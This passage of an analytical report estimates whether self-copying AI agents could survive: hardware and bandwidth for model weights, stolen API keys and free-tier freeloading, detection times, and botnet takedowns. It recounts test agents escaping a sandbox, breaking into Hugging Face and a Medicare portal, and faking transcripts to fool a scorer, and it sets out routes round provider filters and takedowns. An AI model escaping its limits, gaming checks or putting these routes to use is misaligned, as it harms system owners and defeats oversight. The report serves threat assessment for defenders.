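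Inkling 2 Mini, which the American startup Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, is at the other end of the range. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, it has 26.4 billion parameters, takes up about 20 gigabytes and needs a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. Its developer claims a score of 48.2% on DeepSWE.

The table sets machines that can run such models beside typical bots. The figures for cameras, routers and TV boxes are rough typical values.

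| Machine | Memory | Power | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | 64–256 MB | Under 10 W | A bot program |
| Home router | 128 MB–1 GB | 5–20 W | A bot program |
| Android TV box | 1–4 GB | 5–10 W | A bot program, or a very small model |
| Mac with 32 GB | 32 GB | Tens of watts | Inkling 2 Mini |
| Server with one A100 GPU | 80 GB on the GPU | 300–400 W for the GPU | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters |
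| Two servers with 16 H200 GPUs | 2.3 TB on the GPUs | Up to 11 kW for the GPUs | Kimi K3 |

A botnet made up mainly of TV boxes, like Kimwolf, may therefore contain no device that could hold even Inkling 2 Mini. Kimi K3 also needs too much power to run in a home, since its GPUs alone can draw several times what an ordinary household circuit supplies.

A model's speed depends on how many weights the machine reads for each token. For Kimi K3, that is about 52 gigabytes per token at four bits per weight, so a desktop computer that reads its memory at 50 gigabytes a second would generate about one token a second, if it could hold the model at all. Inkling 2 Mini requires reading about 4 gigabytes per token, so the same computer could generate about 12 tokens a second.

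### Moving the weights

*Personality Self-Replicators* compares uploading a terabyte of model weights with uploading a megabyte of agent files. At 10 megabits per second, the weights take nine days and the files take 0.8 seconds. Bots seem to have connections of roughly that speed. The security company PolySwarm reported that Kimwolf's two million devices could together send 30 terabits per second, which would be about 15 megabits per second per device on average.

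At 10 megabits per second, Inkling 2 Mini would take about 4.4 hours to upload and Kimi K3 about 14 days. If defenders removed each copy after 14 days on average, as in the earlier example, an agent that had to upload Kimi K3 itself would finish fewer than one new copy on average before it was removed. The number of copies would therefore shrink even if every attempt worked.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that some agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of uploading them, although nobody had suggested it. A home connection that downloads at 100 megabits per second could fetch Kimi K3 in about 35 hours. Several existing copies could also each send a different part of the file. Upload speed therefore limits an agent with secret weights much more than one that runs on a published model.

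Compression also shortens the transfer. The terabyte model in the example stores each parameter in 16 bits. At four bits, it would be 250 gigabytes and upload in 2.3 days. Moonshot already stores most of Kimi K3's weights in four bits, so the model's 1.56-terabyte size reflects this saving.

### Splitting a model across many devices

If no single device can hold a model, an agent could spread it across many. Each device would hold a few of the model's layers, do its part of the calculation and pass the result on. Every token has to go through all the devices in order, and the model normally can't start the next token until it has finished the previous one.

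With 100 home devices and a 50-millisecond delay between each, one token takes at least 100 × 0.05 = 5 seconds, not counting calculation time. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens to plan and carry out one step would need at least 83 minutes. The 16 H200s in the user's report would need about one minute.

Even this example assumes devices that are better than most bots. Kimi K3 has 93 layers averaging about 17 gigabytes each, so a chain with one layer per device would need 93 devices with that much free memory. A typical TV box has a small fraction of that. Splitting each layer across several devices would allow smaller devices but require more network exchanges for every token.

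An agent could reduce the delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. If each pass yielded four tokens, the 1,000-token step would take about 21 minutes. Many agents could also share the chain, because each device is idle while it waits for the next token. With 100 agents taking turns, the chain could in principle write 20 tokens a second in total, but each agent would still get only one token every 5 seconds. This might suit many slow agents, but not one agent trying to react to a defender.

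Home devices also go offline. If each of the 100 devices is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 37% of the time. Adding a backup for each device raises this to 99% but doubles the number of devices the agent needs. Without backups, defenders could break the chain by cleaning any one device, whereas a botnet keeps working after losing one bot.

Splitting a model across computers works much better over a fast local link. Meta's Muse Spark Open, an open model with 800 billion parameters, needs a terabyte of memory. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that it can run on four linked Mac Studio computers, which cost roughly $38,000. Another approach is to keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory and use a GPU for part of the work. Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 748 billion parameters,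 this way on a single RTX 4090 gaming GPU, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). But even at four bits each, the weights would take up 374 gigabytes, and few home computers have that much memory.

### How many machines could host a model

Few people outside data centres own 16 H200s, and mainly companies and wealthy enthusiasts can afford the Mac Studios that run Muse Spark Open. But millions of machines could probably run a 20-gigabyte model. Apple sells roughly 20 million Macs a year, so if one in twenty had at least 32 gigabytes of memory, Macs alone would add a million a year. Gaming computers with 24-gigabyte graphics cards would add more. One in twenty is a guess, but even at one in fifty the total would exceed a million after a few years.

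It is harder to estimate how often criminals hack such machines. They often use hacked servers to mine cryptocurrency, but much of this mining is for Monero, which ordinary processors can mine well, so a hacked mining server may have no GPU. Counts of mining infections are therefore evidence that criminals can take over powerful computers, but not of how many of those computers could run a model.

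Infected personal computers may be a better guide. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity company Okta, examines data that criminals stole from 5,871 of them. One owner had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game, and people who play games on a computer are probably more likely than most to own a strong graphics card. If 1% of infected personal computers could run a 20-gigabyte model, a botnet of a million could run it on 10,000 computers. The 1% is an assumption, but the share would be close to zero for a botnet of TV boxes.

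Weak devices can still be useful to an agent that carries its own model weights. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, hacked machines with GPUs ran the model, while copies on weaker machines sent questions to the GPU machines and carried out the answers. One strong installation can serve many such copies. The 16 H200s produced about 147 tokens a second when handling 54 requests at once, nearly nine times their rate for a single request.

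The arrangement gives defenders fewer machines to find. Copies on cameras and routers stop working when they lose their connection to a GPU machine, unless they can reach another. Agents that carry their own weights have far fewer machines to hide on than bots do, and an agent that used Kimi K3 would have hardly any outside data centres. But if the model fits on one good home computer, a million possible hosts could be enough to sustain a small population.

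### Stolen access to hosted models

An API-dependent agent can run on a small rented server, and *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that some hosting companies offer one free. Access to a model is harder to get and keep, because paying for it leaves a trail and providers close accounts that they link to abuse. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes how criminals already get around this by using free offers, leaked keys, model servers left open on the internet, and services that accept bitcoin.

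An API key is a password that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can usually use the account. Okta found 24 AI keys that still worked in the data from the 5,871 infected computers. It also found login tokens, which a thief can sometimes use to take over a session without a password. Of the 561 tokens for Anthropic, 164 had not expired.

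The sample may understate what thieves can get, because the criminals gave it away to advertise a paid service and may have kept or sold the most valuable data first. But a working key can be of limited use, because some customers cap spending or accept requests only from their own network addresses.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, has handled cases in which thieves began using a stolen key within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Many providers don't cap spending unless the customer asks. At the running cost used earlier, a dollar an hour per agent, a million dollars would run 1,000 agents for about six weeks. These thieves were supplying "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that pass customers' requests on to the real provider. An agent could buy from such a reseller with anonymous credit, and the provider would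 see only the stolen account.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports 1,748 working keys on public web pages, for 14 services such as cloud platforms and payment companies. They had been exposed for 12 months on average, and about half disappeared within two weeks of the researchers telling those responsible. A rogue population probably couldn't count on a key lasting 12 months, because running many agents on it would produce a large bill for its owner, which an unused key doesn't.

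An agent could also use free access to models. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of chatbots and coding tools into an interface other programs can call. Most of the projects (93%) date from 2026. They contain 1,588 routes to a model, 19% of which can choose or rotate between accounts to combine several free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved. An agent wouldn't have to write this kind of software itself, since the projects are free to download.

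All these routes except the open servers go through a company that can refuse the request. Okta notes that some providers already log out affected users and remove their payment cards when they detect abuse. Losing access is also more serious for an agent than for a bot. A bot that loses its command server runs a fixed routine to look for another, but an agent that loses its last working key can no longer use a model to work out what to do. The agent or its maker would have to prepare in advance, for instance by storing spare keys and a simple script that tries them in turn.

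Agents that reach their model through an API can hide on almost any machine, but their activity is visible to whoever runs the model. Defenders might therefore stop them by cutting off that access, even without finding most copies, unless many companies host a model that the agents can use.

### If capable models get smaller

Small models are catching up with recent larger ones. GLM-5.2, the open model that completed the copying sequence in Anthropic's tests, needed a separate server and scores 46.2% on DeepSWE in Moonshot's comparison. Inkling 2 Mini fits on a good laptop and scores 48.2%. Both scores come from model developers. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Inkling 2 Mini matched the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*. These results don't show that Inkling 2 Mini could copy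 itself. Its developer says it is weaker than larger systems on some hard reasoning tasks and on long exchanges with many instructions, which might matter in a long attack.

To run on a TV box, a model would have to be about 2 gigabytes, a tenth the size of Inkling 2 Mini. It would upload in under half an hour at 10 megabits per second. Enthusiasts already run cut-down versions of Inkling 2 Mini on iPhones, according to Xataka, but phones have more memory than most TV boxes. If a 2-gigabyte model could do the whole copying sequence, weight-carrying agents could run on the same devices as today's largest botnets. API-dependent agents would also benefit, because more companies and private owners could host a model good enough for them.

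The strongest open models are also growing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* had one trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek's Flash line grew from 284 billion in V4-Flash (NVIDIA, 2026) to 748 billion in V4.1-Flash. Defenders can use these larger models, so the skill an agent needs may rise too. Better defensive models don't make it harder to guess a camera's factory password, but they may make it harder to stay hidden on the camera afterwards.

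## How long hostile activity goes unnoticed

Someone has to notice a copy of an AI agent before anyone can remove it. If defenders have a 5% chance each day of spotting a given copy, copies stay hidden for 20 days on average. If it then takes ten days to remove a copy, the mean lifetime used to calculate the reproduction number is 30 days.

### What gives a hacked machine away

Unusual traffic is often the first sign that a device has been infected. A normal camera doesn't flood a website with requests or try thousands of addresses an hour, and its internet provider can see this traffic without access to the camera itself. Security companies also put honeypots online, machines with no legitimate use that record every attempt to break in. A bot that scans at random for new victims will eventually try one, revealing its address to the defenders.

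People notice hostile activity too. The owner of a website flooded with traffic complains to the company that hosts the attacking machines, and a customer whose cloud account is mining cryptocurrency for a thief gets a surprising bill. Operators also make mistakes, such as registering two servers with the same email address or leaving a log file where anyone can read it.

Most of these signs would apply to AI agents, but in different proportions. An agent that carries its own weights has to transfer tens of gigabytes for each copy, and it keeps a GPU busy on a machine whose owner may notice the slowdown. An agent that runs on a small rented server and pays its bills might show almost none of them until it tried to break into something.

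An agent also risks exposure each time it tries to copy itself, which limits what it can gain by being patient. Suppose each attempt succeeds a third of the time and has a 10% chance of exposing the copy, which defenders then remove at once. A copy makes ten attempts on average before its removal and produces 3.3 new copies, whether it tries once an hour or once a month. Slowing down helps only if slower attempts are harder to notice. Otherwise, if defenders might also find the copy for unrelated reasons on any given day, slowing down means it produces fewer new copies.

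### Figures from company networks

Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it. According to Fixed Intel, the median reported by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, shows the global median rising to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant has also seen more intrusions that stayed hidden for one to six months.

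According to Mandiant, victims found the intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, learned of it from an outsider in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. Ransomware gangs, for example, have to contact victims to demand payment, but a rogue AI agent would usually have no reason to announce itself. Victims found about 60% of the intrusions that attackers didn't reveal.

Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 9 days when victims found them and 25 days when someone outside told the victims, according to longform.social. The 25-day figure is probably closer to how long a rogue AI's copy on a home computer would go unnoticed, since households have no security staff. Even that may be an underestimate, because the figures cover Mandiant's clients, which are organisations that can pay for an investigation.

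All these figures describe intrusions that somebody eventually found. The ones that nobody ever finds would raise the median, but by an unknown amount.

The median is also a poor guide to the cases that last longest, and the reproduction number depends on the mean, which those cases raise. Suppose 90% of copies land on machines where someone notices them after 14 days on average, and 10% land on machines where nobody notices them for a year on average. The median time to discovery is then about 11 days, but the mean is 49 days. If each copy reproduced every 10 days until discovery, we would estimate from the median that it barely replaced itself, but it would actually produce almost five copies on average.

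Fast growth also makes lifetimes look shorter than they are, because new copies outnumber old ones and the copies defenders catch are disproportionately young. In the earlier example, an agent makes a copy every 10 days and lasts 14 days on average, but the caught copies would have lasted only 10 days on average. In the simple birth-and-death model, the average lifetime of caught copies equals the time between copies for any steadily growing population. Defenders who relied on this average would calculate a reproduction number of exactly one, however fast the agents were spreading. The bias is probably small in Mandiant's data, because the number of intrusions doesn't double every few weeks, but it could mislead people badly in the early months of an AI outbreak.

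### Hijacked cloud accounts

Most public evidence on how quickly cloud companies catch hijacked accounts comes from individual cases. The thefts that Unit 42 handled show that at least some providers and customers were not watching spending. A customer who checks only the monthly bill would take about 15 days on average to notice a theft that began at a random point in the month.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved two more such cases. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the agents broke into a customer's container at the cloud company Modal on the morning of 9 July and were still running code there on 12 July. Modal said that its platform was not compromised. From 9 to 13 July, the agents also kept stolen data and attack files in someone's account at an unnamed software-storage company, using a login they had found in a public archive of leaked text. OpenAI's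 staff identified that account on 20 July by examining a file the agents had put there.

So both accounts stayed usable for at least three days. At the speed of Palisade's tests, that is more than enough time for an agent to copy itself and leave. But two accounts from one incident are too few to give a typical figure, and the agents were using them as relays and storage, which takes fewer resources and is less conspicuous than running a model there.

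### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require exploiting a known software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

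All the agents could reach Artifactory, a server from which they downloaded software packages. They discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with the messages as their names. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the server between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked.

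The agents had got onto the internet through flaws in Artifactory and collected Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally published. On Saturday 11 July, one of them uploaded a doctored dataset that made a Hugging Face server leak its passwords. Later that day the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines, and within 13 hours of the first command they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

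Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system that uses a language model to separate real security alerts from noise. METR dates the cut-off of the attacker's access to 13 July. Hugging Face's own timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, shows that the attacker was inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

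The agents were also noisy. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's figure of about 17,600 recovered actions over about four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. An intruder that cared about staying hidden would probably have acted much less often, so the two and a half days are better read as the detection time for a careless swarm.

Finding out where the attack came from took another week. Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI got in touch again about some Hugging Face logins it had found among its agents' files. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the logins because the attackers had used them, and realised that the two companies were investigating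 the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for almost two months by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The agents kept using the board |
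| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points | Responders traced it to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agent traffic had crashed Artifactory, and responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator access | Took the server offline, replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
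| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests for identity credentials | Investigated, stopped the tests and traced the attack the next day |

The shutdown came 55 days after the first sighting, although the monitors worked as intended on at least three occasions. People saw a symptom and gave it an innocent explanation. A port sweep doesn't look strange during a hacking test, and OpenAI says that the incident response leaders did not understand what the message board meant. A detection rate that counts every alert would therefore be too high, because only alerts that lead someone to act shorten a copy's life.

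The discovery on 5 July is some evidence for the LessWrong commenter's view that rogue agents would become more visible as they did more. The agents had held administrator access to Artifactory since 26 June, and responders found it because the agents' activity had overloaded the server. The replacement server came online early on 6 July, but 47 hours later agents were reaching the internet through it, and they set up their new message board the same day.

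OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what the system had to find. OpenAI aims to send such alerts within 30 minutes.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way to make the server run instructions through the public reporting page without a password. It saw aggregate statistics and internal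 file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI found the intrusion about eight weeks later, in mid-August, when it reviewed its agents' past activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the message on 11 September, passed it to Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

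Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The breach may have gone unnoticed partly because it had few visible effects. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* calls the portal a dated legacy system and reports that ministers considered the impact minor. The portal held no personal records, so people were unlikely to find their data for sale and complain.

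Mandiant's figures leave out cases like this one, because the victim would probably never have called an investigator. This case came to light only because the developer had kept records of what its agent did. Such records offer a way to avoid the bias towards intrusions that victims found. If AI companies listed every outside system that their agents had broken into, and asked each owner whether and when anyone had noticed, the answers would include intrusions that owners missed as well as ones they noticed. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases give one of each, which is too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on how much the agent does and on who is watching.

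An independent copy that lasted 84 days and reproduced every 10 days would make about eight more copies. The comparison with intrusions is loose, because a single intrusion leaves less to notice than a program that keeps running on a machine.

### Why independent copies would be harder to trace and stop

The agents in both incidents sent commands to other people's machines, but their models ran on OpenAI's computers, so investigators had records they would not have for an independent agent. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board. In their reasoning, the agents often stated what they were doing and that it was outside their task. An agent running from its own copy of the weights on a hacked machine would hold any records itself and could delete them.

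Even with this access, investigating was hard. METR spent six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits. It relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and these were often unreliable. METR also says the data missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. The agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes METR found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Agents that wanted to hide from people would have more reason to perfect the method.

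OpenAI could also switch the agents off. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked the test from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything that used the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found one more version of the model still in use. OpenAI owned every machine and had a list of its models, yet it took nine days to find the last one. No one would have such a list for independent copies, and each would be on a machine with a different owner.

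The agents' work could still do harm after they were stopped. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a secret key and forging code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to get administrator access again. Defenders facing independent agents would have to find both the copies and what they had left behind.

The Hugging Face attack was also partly over before anyone intervened. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. METR does not know why they ended. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they were trying to survive, so the incident is weak evidence of how long agents determined to survive would have lasted.

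Some differences would make independent agents easier to notice. Nobody would excuse their port sweeps as part of a hacking test, and they would have to find their own computing power. If they used a hosted model, the provider might also recognise the attack from their requests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An agent that relied on a commercial API to plan a break-in might run into the same filters, unless it disguised its requests. Hugging Face avoided the filters by running an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, and an agent that carried its own weights would avoid them in the same way.

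Hugging Face removed the agents from its servers a week before anyone knew whose they were. A victim can also remove independent agents this way. But the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and OpenAI ended the rest of the activity through its control of the machines and the model.

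## Seizing command servers, and how botnets return

Police rarely have the control over a botnet that OpenAI had over its agents, because the infected devices belong to people in many countries. But they can seize the operator's command servers and the domain names that lead to them. This can silence a centrally run botnet within hours, though keeping it silent is harder.

### The steps of a seizure

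Investigators start by collecting copies of the bot program and finding out where it gets its commands. For example, researchers at the security companies Proofpoint and IBM X-Force studied StealC, a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. They extracted server addresses and encryption keys from many copies, then wrote a program that posed as a StealC bot, contacted the servers and recorded their replies. According to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026), the researchers also found a flaw in StealC's control panel, which investigators exploited during the takedown.

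The next job is to find the backup channels, and *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes an automatic way to do it. The researchers run the bot program on an isolated machine and send it false replies that its domain names no longer exist. In other runs they break its connections to IP addresses. They then repeat each run for twice as long. A bot with no backup keeps trying the same addresses. A bot with a fixed list of spares tries additional addresses, but the same number in both runs. If the number is higher in the longer run, the bot is either generating new domain names by a formula or looking for other bots to ask. The method classified 97% of 595 samples correctly, but the researchers had tuned it on those same samples, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

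Investigators then ask courts for orders, usually under seal so that the operator gets no warning. They try to seize everything at once, because an operator with one working channel left can use it to send the bots a new address. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 devices, got their seized domain names back by bribing a registrar.

Once defenders hold the domain names, they can redirect the bots to a sinkhole, a server the defenders control, and can also send the bots orders. In April 2011 the FBI replaced the servers of Coreflood, which stole banking logins, with its own and told the bots to disable themselves, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011). German police sent Emotet's bots a file that deleted the program in April 2021, three months after the seizure, and the FBI did much the same to Qakbot in August 2023. Whether police may run code on strangers' computers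 depends on national law. An uninstaller also misses devices that are switched off and leaves behind any other malware the bot installed.

### Why partial seizures fail

Nadji and colleagues also checked how much three earlier takedowns, all led by Microsoft, had missed. Domain names cost less than servers, so operators tend to point many names at the same few servers. The researchers therefore listed every name that had pointed to a botnet's servers in the week before the seizure, and picked out those that known malware used or that had a bad reputation. They then compared how often computers looked up these names with how often computers looked up the names Microsoft had seized.

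The worst result came from the September 2012 action against the Nitol botnet. Microsoft took over the name service for everything under 3322.org and redirected the names it considered malicious. Other names with known links to malware, many of them outside 3322.org, received about 14 times as many lookups as the redirected ones. If all of those other names were malicious, the seizure cut off only about 7% of lookups for malicious names. Some may have been harmless, though, and lookups only roughly indicate how many devices were infected. Microsoft also kept the remaining 3322.org names running on its own, more reliable service, although some of them were probably malicious.

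In the March 2012 action against a Zeus botnet, other suspicious domain names received about twice as many lookups as the names Microsoft had redirected to its sinkhole. The redirection appears to have taken traffic away from a sinkhole that another organisation was already running. The September 2011 action against Kelihos, a spam botnet, went better. Lookups of the seized names stopped the same day, but new versions of Kelihos appeared soon afterwards. The old version could fall back on passing orders from bot to bot, which may have helped the operators restart.

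The same researchers examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could stop 42 of them through domain names alone. Seventeen of the 42 had a list of spare names, and defenders would have to find all of those too. If a botnet can use any of ten names, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they will find all ten only about 60% of the time.

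Operators have also improved their backups since 2013. Kimwolf lost its command domains to takedowns twice in December 2025, according to Unit 42, or at least three times, according to the Chinese security company XLab, as cited in TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Kimwolf's developers responded by moving its command address to the Ethereum Name Service, a directory kept on a blockchain (a public ledger with copies on many computers), where no registrar can suspend a name. The new version reads the directory through any of five public services, and if that fails it contacts a server on Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Unit 42 also found 22 servers in one Russian network that shared a login key. The first appeared on 18 December and the last on 31 January, so the operators took about six weeks to build this set.

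Television boxes don't normally need to query a blockchain, and Unit 42 advises network owners to watch for devices that do. The new channel is hard to seize but fairly easy to spot on a monitored network, though most home networks aren't monitored.

### Which botnets came back

The table covers ten takedowns of botnets and similar services that relied on central servers. A return means that criminals were again using the same malware or service. Where the table says "No known return", the people involved may still have carried on with different software.

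| Target | Date | What defenders took | Arrests | Time until return | Size regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariposa | December 2009 | Domain names | Three, in February 2010 | Weeks; no known return after the arrests | Unclear |
| Rustock | March 2011 | Servers in seven US cities | None | No known return | None |
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Command servers; FBI sent a stop order | None | No known return | None |
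| DNSChanger | November 2011 | Servers that misdirected victims' web traffic | Six | No known return | None |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Several hundred servers; police sent an uninstaller | Two | 10 months | About 130,000 devices, against 1.6 million before |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Command servers; FBI sent an uninstaller | None | 3.5 months | Small campaigns |
| 911 S5 | May 2024 | Servers and domain names | One, the alleged administrator | No known return | None |
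| Lumma | May 2025 | About 2,300 domain names | None | Weeks | Close to its former level |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf | March 2026 | Domain names and rented servers | One, in May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| StealC | June 2026 | Servers and domain names | None reported | Under 5 months | At least 102 servers |

The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet over about nine months before the seizure, while the network company Lumen counted 130,000 over about four months after its return. Because the second count covers a shorter period, Emotet came back smaller, but by less than these figures suggest. Lumma recovered much faster. Microsoft found it on 394,000 Windows computers in the two months before the seizure, and by July 2025 the security company Trend Micro saw it attacking nearly as many accounts as before.

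Lumma and StealC are password stealers, which often run once and then delete themselves. Cutting off existing infections does their operators little harm, because they can resume without the old machines once they have a working server and a flow of new victims.

Mariposa, DNSChanger and 911 S5 ended after police arrested central figures in each operation. The two Emotet arrests, in Ukraine, did not include its leaders. Rustock and Coreflood ended with nobody in custody, so arrests are not always necessary. Ten well-known cases can't show more than that, and many others went worse. Antonakakis, who co-wrote *Beheading Hydras*, wrote in the notice for a USENIX conference discussion, *Revisiting Takedowns*, that only a handful of takedowns could be objectively judged successes and that practitioners were often left to deal with the aftermath of the failures.

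### What happened to Aisuru and Kimwolf

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rival botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. US authorities also seized services that supported 45 platforms selling traffic floods, and at least one of those platforms had worked with Kimwolf, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026).

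The best public measure of what the seizure achieved is the number of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from these attacks, counted about 130 above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare says was "possibly" a result of the police action.

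That explanation fits the timing badly. The seizure came on 19 March, and the largest attacks became six times as common in the next quarter. Even the third-quarter figure is nearly double the level before the seizure. The arrest in May might explain some of the later fall, but quarterly totals can't separate its effect from other causes, such as customers changing their tactics. The figures are poor evidence that the seizure worked, but they don't show that Kimwolf itself recovered either, because rivals could have carried out the attacks.

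Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* argues that the operators were already abandoning the command system that the authorities seized, since Unit 42 found the version with the blockchain directory on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure. This is plausible, but Unit 42 does not estimate how many devices had received the new version by then. Clubic also reports that Dysphoria, a 200,000-device botnet, uses the same kind of directory. Cloudflare lists Dysphoria among the new variants that kept such attacks going in the third quarter.

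### Operation Endgame

Most seizures are single events, but Operation Endgame, which police forces in Europe and North America launched in May 2024, is an attempt at repeated action. It concentrates on programs that give other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to computers. By November 2026 it had acted against 17 kinds of malware, obtained 47 arrest warrants, and seized or frozen more than €270 million, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*.

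| Phase | Servers | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | IcedID, Smokeloader, Pikabot, Trickbot and others |
| May 2025 | About 300 | New variants and successor groups |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium |
| June 2026 | 326 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC |
| November 2026 | 235 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC |

These five phases took down about 2,000 servers. Arrests have been much rarer. The campaign's news page, Operation Endgame, mentions four arrests in 2024, the detention of five Smokeloader customers, and the arrest of the main VenomRAT suspect in Greece in November 2025. According to the page, the May 2025 phase partly targeted groups that had re-emerged after the previous year's takedowns. DanaBot, one of that phase's targets, had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers,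 disrupting criminal gangs*.

StealC is the clearest example of malware returning after its servers were seized. The June 2026 action seized nearly 200 servers and about 50 domain names from StealC and Amadey, a program that often installs it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*. StealC's operators changed their systems and started again, partly on the servers of Virtualine/Omegatech, a bulletproof host that police shut down in late October. In November investigators seized another 102 StealC servers. According to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026), the official announcement reported no arrests, so the operators remain free to try a third time.

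The two StealC actions were about 138 days apart, and Endgame's phases were five to twelve months apart. By the formula for periodic sweeps, a population that lost 90% of its copies every 138 days would survive as long as it doubled faster than about every 41 days. The agent with a reproduction number of 1.4 doubles about every 24 days, so it would multiply roughly fiftyfold between sweeps. Each sweep would have to remove about 98% of the copies to stop the population from growing. Police operations on Endgame's timetable could therefore wear down a criminal business that takes months to rebuild and still fail against software that rebuilds itself in weeks.

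### The market for DDoS attacks

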